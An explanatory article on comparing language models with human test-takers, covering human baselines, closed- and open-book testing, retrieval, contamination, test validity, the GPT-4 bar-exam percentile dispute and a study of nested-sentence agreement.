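# Comparing language models with human test-takers in closed-book and open-book exams

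## How people and language models sit exams

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever writing it receives, one word or part of a word at a time. It can take an exam by continuing each question with an answer. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gathered 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including practice questions for the US Medical Licensing Examination, and tested the models of the time on them. Researchers call a fixed set of questions with agreed answers a benchmark, and they usually report a model's result on it as a single percentage.

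In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out that a reader cannot judge how much risk a model poses from a score of 60% alone. The exam might be one that any adult passes, or one that specialists fail. A human baseline, which is the scores of people who took the same test as the model, provides a point of comparison.

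People want a human baseline for different reasons. In biosecurity, they worry that a model lets an inexperienced person do what used to take a trained expert, so it matters how well both do unaided. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked whether a linguist could give a model the labelling work that normally goes to a student assistant. Developers often want to say that a model has reached or passed "human level". Yet the baseline is often missing. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 reports introducing benchmarks of questions about images. They found that 52 gave no human score, and a further 28% gave a score without the number of people it was based on.

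### What goes into the prompt

A model receives the exam as a prompt, which is text for it to continue. Hendrycks and colleagues began theirs with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, then gave the question and its four options, and ended with the word "Answer:". They compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D as the next piece of text, and took the most likely letter as its answer. Newer models usually write out some reasoning first. Hartmann told them to end with the chosen category as a single word so that a script could mark the answers.

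A prompt may also contain worked examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, supplies the terms for this. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt has one solved example, and a few-shot prompt has several (typically 10 to 100 in that paper, at most five in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues). The model reads the examples as additional text, and they do not change its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes the examples as a pattern that maps inputs to outputs.

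Including examples in the prompt can raise a model's score considerably. On WebQuestions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, GPT-3 scored 14.4% zero-shot, 25.3% one-shot and 41.5% few-shot. On TriviaQA's quiz questions, its score rose only from 64.3% zero-shot to 71.2% few-shot. Brown and colleagues suspected that the style of WebQuestions was unfamiliar to the model, in which case some of the gain came from seeing what sort of answer the test required. People need that kind of help too. A person asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" may well be unsure which columns to include. Brown and colleagues thought one-shot, and sometimes zero-shot, was the fairest comparison with people, since workers hired online commonly see one example before starting.

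Besides adding examples, testers can paste in documents, or connect a search tool, as Hartmann did for the most recent models. In *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026), a study of university programming exams, the models submitted code to an automatic judge and then had a limited number of rounds to fix what had failed.

### What a person brings to the desk

People taking an exam have a time limit, get tired, and may not care about the result. Hartmann's 73 human participants each spent about an hour sorting 48 Reddit comments by whether "they" meant a group, nobody in particular or one specific person. They could take breaks at any time, and those recruited online earned £15 an hour, a high rate for the platform. All participants saw the comments in random order, because an earlier comment can affect the answer to a later one. The models received each comment in a separate prompt,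 which prevented this effect.

In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) describe a basic difference between people and algorithms, which is that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring, while human memory and attention fail. They advise researchers to prevent needless fatigue unless they are studying it, and to include easy items that show who has stopped paying attention. Low motivation can also distort the comparison. If people in a human baseline have little reason to try, their score will be too low, and the model will look more capable than it is, or more dangerous in a safety test. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the time allowed, the resources available and the incentives.

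Small details of the set-up can change human scores substantially. Kang and colleagues varied only how long people saw a picture and whether they read the question before or after seeing it. Accuracy on one benchmark shifted by 24 percentage points.

### Which people

Crowd workers are the most common choice of human test-takers. They do small paid tasks through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, and a researcher can recruit hundreds of them quickly. They rely on whatever they already know about the subject. On the 57-subject test, they scored 34.5%.

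A novice is a test-taker with no training in the subject of the test. Every study has to specify the rest of a novice's education, because a novice in virology may have left school at sixteen or may hold a doctorate in physics. A crowd worker is not necessarily a novice, since some of the people answering medical questions on Prolific may be nurses.

Students who have just finished a course provide another baseline. The programming study compared ten models with the 120 students who sat the real exam, using the same eight problems. Practitioners use the subject at work, though they may not have opened a textbook in years. Experts provide the highest baseline, but their scores are often the least reliable. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real candidates where they could find it (about 87% for the medical licensing exam) and an educated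 guess elsewhere. "Expert" can also mean different things, so McCaslin and colleagues want each report to give the field and the education or experience of the people it describes.

Human scores also depend on how they are calculated. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examines SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tasks whose "human performance" scores were calculated in different ways. For one task, researchers averaged individual scores. For another, they pooled the answers by majority vote, which tends to cancel out individual mistakes. For a third, they included only workers who had already reached 65% accuracy.

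Hartmann's study shows how far apart such figures can lie on a single task:

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers who claimed expertise in English language | 68.5% |
| Crowd workers without it | 69.0% |
| Better half of the participants, after screening | 78.5% |
| Local students with strong results in linguistics | 80.8% |
| Majority vote of 48 people | 86.2% |
| Best model (Kimi K3, with web search) | 94.5% |
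| Best single person | 95.7% |

There were only seven local students, and their lead over the crowd workers was not statistically significant. Still, the human scores differ enough that the model either wins easily or loses narrowly, depending on which score it is compared with.

### Closed and open books

Test-takers may consult nothing during a closed-book exam, but in an open-book exam they may use reference material, either a fixed packet of notes and set texts or the live internet. Quentin (2022) notes in *Open-book exams*, a review for the English exam board AQA, that looking things up takes time, so an open-book exam has to run longer, which tires people, or have fewer questions, which makes the marks less reliable. Closed-book exams are a natural test of recall, while open-book exams put more weight on analysis.

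Machine-learning researchers borrowed the terms "closed-book" and "open-book". An early example is *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018), which pairs some 6,000 four-option science questions with a "book" of 1,326 elementary facts. One question asks which of four objects lets the most heat through. The book states that metal conducts heat, but the test-taker has to know that a steel spoon is metal.

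The current use of "closed-book" and "open-book" for language models dates from 2020. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained Google's T5 model further on pairs of questions and answers, then asked it new questions with no accompanying text. They named this "closed-book question answering", comparing the model to a student who has to memorise everything before the test, and likened systems that search a collection of texts to students taking an open-book exam. Within months, other researchers were classifying their results as closed-book or open-book. Brown and colleagues noted that their own closed-book test was stricter because it also ruled out the extra training on questions.

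For a model, closed-book means answering with no supplied text and open-book means answering with it. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022) repeats the exam analogy for both settings. *NanoKnow* (2026) refines it by comparing a relevant passage from the model's training data to a textbook, and the exact passage a question was written from to the answer booklet. Usage varies somewhat. *Perhaps PTLMs Should Go to School* (Ciosici, Cecil and colleagues, 2021) reserves "closed book" for a model that has already read the relevant textbook, and compares a model that has not to a person who takes the test before taking the class. There is disagreement about whether a model without search resembles a student without notes, and "semi-open-book" is one alternative label.

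### Stored knowledge and retrieval

A language model's stored knowledge is what it can answer from its trained weights alone. Research papers call this parametric knowledge, because the weights are the model's parameters. It can't be looked up directly like text in a book. Roberts and colleagues complained that T5 spread its knowledge through the parameters in a way they could not explain, and that it made up plausible answers when it was uncertain. Researchers usually find out what a model has stored by asking it questions. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) counts a fact as known to a model if the model answers the question correctly with no text supplied.

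Retrieval means finding passages in a document collection and putting them in the model's prompt. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, give a clear early version. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. One program turned every chunk into a list of numbers, a second did the same for the question, and the system picked out the handful of chunks whose numbers matched the question's best. A language model then read the question together with each of these chunks. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and retrieved chunks *z*, the probability of the answer was roughly

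p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

with the sum running over the retrieved chunks. Each chunk, in other words, has a say in the answer in proportion to how relevant it looked.

A model can still use its stored knowledge when it retrieves text. On one set of questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues gave the right answer in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved chunk contained it. An open-book score therefore reflects both what the model found and what it had already stored, much as a student's open-book mark does. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a way to turn retrieved information into stored knowledge by training it into an added set of weights, after which the model can use it without searching.

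### Chance level

Random guessing on a multiple-choice exam will still get some questions right. The expected score from guessing, called the chance level, is 50% on true/false questions, 25% on questions with four options, and 20% on questions with five. Every question on the 57-subject test had four options, so the crowd workers' score of 34.5% was only 9.5 percentage points above chance.

The same percentage can thus represent very different performances. Ciosici and colleagues used true/false statements, and T5 scored about 60% when it could search the textbook, ten points above chance. On a four-option exam, 60% would be 35 points above chance. A correction for guessing can put the two scores on one scale. Kang and colleagues drew questions with two to five options from ten benchmarks and cut every question to two options so that they could pool the results. When they restored the original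 options for 192 of the questions and gave them to a new group, human accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower.

### One question, four takers

Suppose a geology exam includes this question. A grey rock barely fizzes in cold dilute hydrochloric acid, but fizzes freely once some of it has been scratched to powder. Is the rock mostly (A) calcite, (B) dolomite, (C) quartz or (D) gypsum? The answer is dolomite.

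A bookkeeper who has never studied geology takes the exam without notes. She vaguely remembers from school that acid makes chalk fizz, but can't connect this with any of the four names, so she guesses. A second bookkeeper, also untrained, has a textbook. He finds "acid test" in the index, reads that calcite fizzes at once and dolomite only as a powder, and answers correctly after six minutes, a pace too slow to finish the exam. A student who completed the course last spring has no notes, but once dripped acid on both minerals in a practical class and answers in ten seconds. A language model without search receives the question in a zero-shot prompt and returns "B" from its weights.

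Over the whole paper of 40 questions, their invented results might look like this:

| Taker | Material during the test | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | none | 12 | 30% |
| Novice | textbook | 26 | 65% |
| Trained student | none | 32 | 80% |
| Language model | no search, no supplied text | 28 | 70% |

The model beats both bookkeepers and loses to the student, and a report could truthfully print 30%, 65% or 80% as the human score.

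## Whether an exam score means the same for a model as for a person

If a geology student scores 70% on an exam, her teacher can conclude that she has learned most of the course and will probably cope with the next one. Researchers disagree about whether the same score supports similar conclusions about a language model.

Defenders of the comparison argue that a model's mark shows where it stands in a class of students if it answers the same paper and the markers grade every script on one scale without knowing who wrote it. Critics reply that teachers wrote and tested the exam for people. Teachers rely on facts about how people learn when they draw conclusions from a student's mark, and those facts may not hold for a program trained on much of the internet.

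### The model's script in the students' pile

For *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) added a ChatGPT script to the student scripts from a second-year algorithms exam at the University of Tübingen. The exam had ten exercises worth 40 points in total, including short proofs, multiple-choice questions and graphs to draw. They gave ChatGPT every question as text, including the figures, which the exam's source file described in code, and copied its answers by hand onto the official sheets. Ten teaching assistants who did not know about the experiment then marked the script along with about 200 from students, each marking one exercise. Both ChatGPT and some of the students gave some strange answers.

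ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, scored 20.5 points on an exam with a pass mark of 20. One marking assistant had overlooked a mistake that would have lowered the score to 20. The students averaged 23.9. GPT-4 later scored about 24 on the same exam, but this time the marking was not blind.

Those marks are now history, but the design has lasted. Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, applied it to a whole first year of mathematics at a British university: eight exams from 2024–25 with 33 questions, which the students sat without notes. The model was the version of GPT-4o behind ChatGPT in March 2025. It answered each question five times, and the researchers copied the answers by hand into 40 scripts, which went to the markers with everyone else's. Over the eight exams the model averaged 71.1, a low first-class mark, and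 the 128 students who had sat all eight averaged 69.1. The difference was not statistically significant. Individual modules looked quite different:

| Module | Model | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Multivariable Calculus | 86.2 | 63.7 |
| Real Analysis | 81.4 | 67.2 |
| Calculus and Probability | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Applied Mathematics | 74.2 | 69.4 |
| Mechanics and Dynamics | 71.6 | 65.5 |
| Groups and Matrices | 63.6 | 70.6 |
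| Logic and Linear Algebra | 61.4 | 74.0 |
| Integration | 53.8 | 66.8 |

The model had only a three-sentence prompt and no lecture notes, so Walker and colleagues call their result a crude lower bound. They already expected it to be out of date.

Reports from 2026 mostly show higher marks under looser conditions. At the University of Maryland, law professors gave their spring finals to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and graded it on the same curve as their students. It earned two A+ grades and nothing below a B+ in eight exams, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). A shared curve puts the model and the students on the same scale, but it doesn't prevent a professor from knowing which exam is the model's. In Japan, an AI company called LifePrompt gave ChatGPT that spring's entrance exams for the University of Tokyo, and teachers from a large prep school marked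 the written answers. According to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026), it scored 503 out of 550 in science, 50 points above the best human candidate. AI had failed the university's exams in 2024, according to Kyodo News's *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams*.

A Chinese test was marked more carefully. In *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026), the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) gave eight models that year's gaokao, the national university entrance exam, and had two experienced teachers mark the essays and worked answers blind. Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 shared first place in the science stream with 708 out of 750, which would have put them among the top candidates in Guangdong province.

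There are good arguments for comparing models with students by exam score. Examiners can't observe a student's thinking, so they judge a proof by checking whether each step follows, and they can check a model's proof the same way. Blind marking matters more than usual here because early chatbots often gave odd answers that a marker could read generously or harshly. Students in a real exam also have a strong reason to try, unlike many paid crowd workers.

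For some purposes, the mark alone is enough. Walker and colleagues wanted to know whether universities could safely set the usual questions for students to answer unsupervised. If a model averages a first on those questions, they cannot, however the model produced its answers, because a high mark no longer shows that the student has learned the course. Bordt and von Luxburg, by contrast, expressly refused to conclude from ChatGPT's pass that it understood any computer science, though one would expect some understanding in a person who passed.

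### From a mark to a conclusion

Specialists in testing use the word "construct" for the ability that a test is meant to measure. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the modern view that validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of a test score. Validity therefore belongs to the interpretation rather than the test, although people often call a test itself valid or invalid. Construct validity concerns the interpretation that the score measures the construct. An exam can support a conclusion about one group of test-takers without supporting the same conclusion about another.

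The psychometrician Michael Kane described validation as an argument with several steps, each of which needs its own evidence. For a student who gets 30 out of 40 in the algorithms exam, the argument would run roughly like this:

| Inference | What the teacher concludes | What this assumes about people |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The mark reflects the quality of her answers | Very little, if the marking is blind and consistent |
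| Generalisation | She would do about as well on another paper from the same syllabus | People can't memorise thousands of solved problems, so they have to learn methods |
| Extrapolation | She can choose a suitable algorithm when writing real programs | Anyone who has learned this much also has the simpler skills that the exam leaves out |
| Decision | She may take the advanced course | Students with marks like hers have coped before |

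Blind marking protects the scoring step. It does nothing for the other three, which rest on long experience with human students.

The mathematics results allow a rough check on whether performance in one module generalises to others. The students' averages over the eight modules had a standard deviation of 15.1 points. If each student's eight marks had been unrelated, high and low marks would largely have cancelled out, and the standard deviation would have been only about 6 (the square root of the sum of the squared module standard deviations, divided by eight). So students who did well in one module tended to do well in the rest, which lets a teacher predict one mark from another.

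The model's averages had a spread of only 1.5. Because all 165 answers came from one model, this figure estimates how much its average would change if it sat the whole year again. Walker and colleagues describe the model as markedly more consistent than the students, but no student sat the year five times, so there is no comparable figure for them. The model's results varied more across subjects, with module averages from 53.8 to 86.2, while the class averages ranged from 63.7 to 75.4. Class averages are bound to look fairly level, since lecturers pitch their papers at the class. Still, the model's mark in Multivariable Calculus would have been a poor guide to its mark in Integration.

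The model got its low Integration mark because it relied on theorems that British students usually meet in their third year, while the markers expected a proof from first-year material. Such an answer from a student would suggest missed lectures, but the model had no information about what the lectures covered. The Chinese teachers found a similar problem, as some models reached correct answers by methods from outside the school syllabus and risked losing marks for their working.

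Two test-takers with the same total can also get different questions wrong, and in different ways. At Tübingen, GPT-3.5 did very well on a dynamic programming exercise, where students tended to struggle, but badly on exercises that asked for the workings of standard algorithms, which were among the easiest for students. A teacher who knew only that a candidate had passed would have assumed that the candidate was stronger on the standard algorithms than on dynamic programming.

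### Contamination

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. A student who has seen the paper in advance has cheated, and the teacher would throw out the mark. With a model, contamination can happen without anybody intending it, because developers train on so much of the web that the data includes old exams and their solutions. Peh and colleagues apply to AI the psychologist Samuel Messick's term for the general problem, "construct-irrelevant easiness", which means that something other than the skill being tested makes questions easier for some candidates.

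The best-known evidence comes from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. Horace He pointed out that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. If a problem's age made no difference, the chance that all ten solved problems were old ones would be 1 in 184,756. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University discussed the result in 2023 in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*.

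To check whether the newer problems were just harder, Narayanan and Kapoor compared problems from different times in 2021, the year in which GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September, and the contests are unlikely to have become so much harder within a week. When Narayanan and Kapoor typed in only the title of a problem, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest it came from. It had no internet access, so the link must have come from memory.

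OpenAI checked its exam questions for contamination by taking three random 50-character stretches from each and searching the training text for exact matches. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed. Contamination could greatly inflate the scores of older systems. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* cites a closed-book test of the BART model on WebQuestions, in which accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% on questions where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training.

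The obvious remedy is to test models on a new exam. OpenAI used recent problems for its official Codeforces result, and GPT-4 did very poorly on them. Later models have done much better on new exams. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) describes a reporter's test of three chatbots on the latest Korean university entrance exam. The paid Claude Opus 5.5 got all 74 English reading and mathematics questions right. Training on leaked answers can't explain this perfect score, because examiners had only just released the exam. The free version of ChatGPT got full marks in English but only 32 out of 46 in mathematics, so the result of such a comparison depends a good deal on which product is tested.

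Solutions to a new national exam spread online within hours, so a tester who uses one also has to switch off web search. In the Korean test, settings and tool use differed between the chatbots. The Chinese newspaper pieced its questions together from versions already circulating online and ran the models through their ordinary web pages.

New questions don't rule out help from memorisation, because a new question may still closely resemble hundreds of old ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call memorisation a spectrum, and argue that a model that has seen many near-copies of a question can answer it with much shallower reasoning than a person would need. Defenders of the comparison can point out that students also practise on past papers, but no student works through every solved exam on the web, so examiners have never had to guard against that much practice.

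Research mathematics offers questions that are further from anything in print. Wang (王, 2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, reported on a test for which ten mathematicians each supplied a problem they had solved but not published. Anonymous experts marked the answers of four AI systems, and the best, from ETH Zurich, solved six. Memory alone can hardly explain that result, but several models borrowed known methods, and sometimes whole passages, from earlier papers without citing them. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the project, was not sure that the four unsolved problems were harder than the others. She thought their direction and the ideas needed to prove them were further from the published literature. If she is right, a question's difficulty for people, which exam setters have always used to grade their questions, is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model.

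### Reworded questions and missing ones

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tested generalisation more directly. She took a question from an MBA exam that ChatGPT could answer and changed some details in ways that would not trouble a person. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got the new version wrong. This was a single question, and Narayanan and Kapoor wanted a larger experiment. A reader commented on their post that GPT-4 answered Mitchell's version correctly every time they tried it, so the example is now weak evidence about models in general. The method is still useful, because a tester can reword any exam and see whether the score holds. If it does, the model is unlikely to have relied on memorised wording, though it may still be matching questions to familiar types.

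Extrapolation has the opposite problem, because examiners leave out what every candidate already knows. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave VentureBeat an example from zoology. Every animal is born, lives for a while and dies, and how long it lives depends partly on its species and partly on luck. No biology exam covers this because every student knows it, yet nobody could run a laboratory or a barnyard without knowing it. Messick calls this construct under-representation, meaning that the test leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure. The gap does little harm with human candidates, since any person who has got as far as the exam has the missing part. A model may not have it, and examiners can't tell from the mark whether it does.

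An examiner could add the missing questions, and for animal lifespans that would be easy. But nobody has a list of everything that examiners take for granted about people, so the examiner would always be guessing which questions to add.

Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the bar exam, which American lawyers take to get their licence, puts too much weight on subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at. They also expected a model to struggle with a new judicial decision because it would have little to draw on. The Maryland professors later saw a similar problem. According to TaxProf Blog, OpenAI's o3 got its lowest grade of 2025 in administrative law because the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron*, a central precedent, after the model's training data ended. The professors considered this fixable. A tester could paste the new ruling into the prompt, although that raises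 the question of whether human test-takers should get notes too.

### Whether the questions work alike for both

Psychologists who compare groups of people, such as speakers of two languages, have a formal test for this kind of problem. They check for measurement invariance, which means that the questions measure the same thing in both groups. A common model of the score *x* on question *i* is

x_i = ν_i + λ_i θ + ε_i,

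where θ is the test-taker's ability, ν_i reflects how easy the question is, λ_i how strongly the score on it depends on ability, and ε_i is noise. Strong invariance requires the same ν_i and λ_i in both groups. A weaker version, metric invariance, requires only the same λ_i. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) makes such a check a condition for comparing people with models at all, on educational tests as well as psychological ones.

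The clearest results so far come from personality and attitude questionnaires. *GYROval* (2026) summarises work by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 such questionnaires to 56 models. The questionnaires contain opposed statements, such as "I enjoy parties" and "I avoid parties". People who accept one tend to reject the other, and the correlation between their scores on the two kinds of statement ranged from −0.69 to −0.82. For the models it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, so a model that agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite. Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with any statement, explained 81–90% of the variation in the models' answers and 9–16% of the variation in people's.

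These results apply only loosely to exams, because an integral has a correct answer and a statement like "I enjoy parties" doesn't. The Tübingen exercises suggest that exam questions can work differently for models and people, since the exercises that were easiest for students were hard for GPT-3.5. A single exam script can't establish this, because estimating ν_i and λ_i for models requires many models of differing ability. Five runs of one ChatGPT version aren't enough either.

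Applied strictly, the requirement would also rule out many comparisons between people. *GYROval* describes a dispute over an index of social values that researchers use to compare countries. One analysis found that the index lacks invariance between countries, and Christian Welzel, who created the index, rejects the strict requirement altogether.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends naming the behaviour that the test recorded and keeping the human term for cases where someone has shown that the measurements are equivalent. Under that rule, a report could say that a model "averaged 71% on eight first-year mathematics exams", but it would need more evidence to say that the model "has mastered first-year mathematics". Walker and colleagues do use the word "mastery", but they define it as high exam marks and admit that this falls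 short of the usual meaning.

### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

Anyone who accepts a model's score still has to decide which people to compare it with. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The score was about 298, and the usual passing score is 270.

Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked into where the percentile came from. It matched a chart for the February bar exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the bar in February have failed it the previous July, and they score well below the July candidates. Martínez left GPT-4's score alone and changed only the comparison group:

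| Compared with | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates, mostly resitting | about 90 | about 69 |
| July candidates | about 68 | about 48 |
| First-time candidates | about 62 | about 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | about 48 | about 15 |

The two lower rows are estimates, because the organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. Martínez took the average score of first-time candidates, 287.6, worked out the spread from New York's pass rate and assumed that scores follow a bell curve. GPT-4's score is only ten points above that average. For the bottom row, Martínez removed everyone below the pass mark. The researchers who ran the original test rejected the lower percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

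Whether GPT-4 would have got a licence depends on the pass mark, so no percentile is needed. The bottom row is the best comparison with practising lawyers, particularly for the essays, which are closer to lawyers' everyday work. The February candidates are probably not the right comparison group for any question.

Members of the research team marked GPT-4's essays themselves, using sample answers from successful candidates instead of the official marking guide. They later sent blinded samples to independent lawyers, who gave the same marks or higher ones. This addresses the suspicion of favouritism, but the lawyers lacked the training official bar examiners get, so it remains unclear whether their marks are on the same scale as the human candidates' marks.

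### Claims of superhuman performance

A percentile refers to a definite group of people, but writers who call a system "superhuman" often don't specify which people they are comparing it with. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Tedeschi and colleagues re-examined SuperGLUE and a second benchmark on which systems had overtaken the human score. On SuperGLUE, the best systems beat people on six of ten tasks.

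In the comparisons studied, people and systems had mostly not answered the same questions. The systems took the full test, while people answered only a sample, which for one set of yes/no questions was 3% of the total. On another task, the human workers earned $3.60 an hour, which may partly explain why they scored lower than the systems. Some of the answer keys were also wrong. The key for one reading question marked "mass of the object" as correct and "the object's mass" as incorrect. A system trained on similar data can learn these quirks and gain marks, while a careful human reader loses marks.

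Most of these faults can be fixed, and a good university exam avoids them. In the mathematics study, students and model were given the same 33 questions, and the students had their degrees at stake. Tedeschi and colleagues also wanted any system with a claim to human-level understanding to explain its answers, as people can, and this demand is harder to meet. Exams that give marks for working partly meet it, but a model's explanation may be correct and still not describe how the model arrived at the answer.

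Tedeschi and colleagues found no real evidence of superhuman performance in the language models of the time. They also admitted that, without results from properly designed tests, nobody could claim that people were still better.

The 2026 exam results seem to conflict. ChatGPT scored 50 points more than the best human candidate in Tokyo, while the Maryland professors judged GPT-5.5 "far short of superhuman". Part of the difference comes from the scales. The best human candidate in Tokyo scored roughly 453 out of 550, so a model could still score much higher. A law school curve stops at A+, so a model that wrote far better answers than every student would get the same grade as the best of them.

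## Giving people and models the same test conditions

Defenders and critics of exam comparisons argue mainly about what an exam can measure. Other researchers accept the comparison if people and models take the test under the same conditions. The idea comes from comparative psychology, in which researchers compare people with other animals. A monkey may fail a memory test because its memory is poor, or because the researchers didn't convey what the test required. A psychologist has to rule out the second explanation before concluding anything about the monkey's memory.

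Similar misunderstandings can happen with a language model. People in an experiment usually get instructions, some practice and a reason to try, whereas a model may get only the question. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites a distinction that the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applies to this problem, between performance (what a test-taker does on a given test) and competence (what it is able to do). According to *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, Firestone advises making tests fair by placing human limits on machines, placing machine limits on people, and fitting the task to whoever is taking it.

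### A dispute about nested sentences

Lampinen's case study concerns subject-verb agreement. In a sentence that begins "The actors that the boy behind the daughters", the next word should be "interrupts" rather than "interrupt", because its subject is "boy". But the nouns before and after "boy" are plural, which makes the plural verb tempting. Linguists call such a sentence nested because the clause about the boy sits inside the sentence about the actors, and the verb for "actors" comes after it.

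Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, gave such openings to four versions of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and compared the probabilities of the singular and plural verbs. The models made almost no mistakes on the inner verb when it came straight after its noun ("the boy interrupts"). When three more words came in between, such as "behind the daughters", and a singular noun stood between two plural ones, the models preferred the wrong verb more than half the time. This is worse than guessing, so they were evidently matching the verb to the wrong noun.

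The human results came from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). In that experiment, 61 psychology students in Milan read 540 Italian sentences over two sessions, at one word every half-second, and reported any that contained a mistake. Each session began with 40 practice sentences, and after every sentence the screen showed the Italian for "Good!" or "Too bad...". Even so, the students did only marginally better than chance on the hardest verb (p = 0.028).

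*Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) objected that the students had instructions and long practice, while the models were tested zero-shot. The students also knew that the experimenter wanted correct answers. A language model has learned to continue many kinds of text, including hurried forum posts, so a bare sentence opening doesn't indicate that careful grammar should follow.

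To bring the conditions closer, Lampinen put a few correct sentences before each test sentence and gave the text to Chinchilla, a much larger model from Google DeepMind. The two-example prompt had only easy sentences, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy". The eight-example prompt also had one or two with more words between the inner noun and its verb. No example had a singular noun between two plural ones, and none shared a noun, verb or preposition with the test. The table gives error rates on the inner verb for four types of sentence. The students saw these sentences in Italian.

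| Type of sentence | Chinchilla, no examples | Two examples | Eight examples | Students, first attempt after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actors that the boy behind the daughters … | 91.8% | 19.2% | 15.8% | 53.7% |
| The actors that the boy behind the daughter … | 40.8% | 5.9% | 6.2% | 61.8% |
| The actor that the boy behind the daughters … | 72.0% | 7.6% | 8.0% | 32.7% |
| The actor that the boy behind the daughter … | 25.3% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 14.5% |

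With two examples, Chinchilla also made fewer mistakes on every type of sentence than the students did on average over the whole experiment. On the hardest type, a model a tenth of its size had an error rate of 24.6% with two examples and 21.6% with eight. Lampinen then added another layer of nesting, as in "The people whom the actors that the boy…". Chinchilla's error rate rose to 38.7%, still lower than the students' rate on the hardest sentences without the extra layer.

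The examples seem to have helped mainly by indicating what kind of text would follow. Eight correct sentences with no nesting brought the model's errors on the hardest type well below the students'. Instructions helped much less. A prompt that described a study on language comprehension and included a request for correct grammar barely changed the results. Another prompt, which introduced the sentences as examples from the linguist Noam Chomsky, helped more but left the model worse than chance on the hardest type. Giving Chinchilla the students' instruction sheet would therefore not have matched the conditions, although Lampinen expects instructions to help more with models trained to follow them.

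Lampinen also reanalysed how the 55 students who completed the experiment did on their first attempt at each type of sentence after practice. On the hardest type, they missed 53.7% of the mistakes. With so few students, the margin of error is roughly 13 points either way, so they may have been guessing or doing somewhat better. They made fewer errors as they saw more of these sentences, but each student saw only five, and the trend was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). If students tended to press "correct" when in doubt, they would also have missed more mistakes than by guessing. The reanalysis gives good reason to doubt that people handle these sentences well at first, but it doesn't prove that they start at chance.

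The test conditions still differed in some ways. The model read English and had to choose the verb at once, while the students could wait until the end of the sentence to report a mistake. The model's lead also depended on the prompt. With two examples, only one of them nested, its error rate on the hardest type was about as high as the students'. We can be fairly confident that the lack of examples caused the models' apparent failure, since Chinchilla also failed without them and needed only two. It is less certain how far models are ahead of people on this task.

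Later papers mostly accept the result but disagree about what it means. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) concludes that, after a few examples, models can handle such sentences as well as people can, and that people may need some experience too. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) attributes the models' success to their perfect access to large amounts of earlier text, which human memory doesn't provide.

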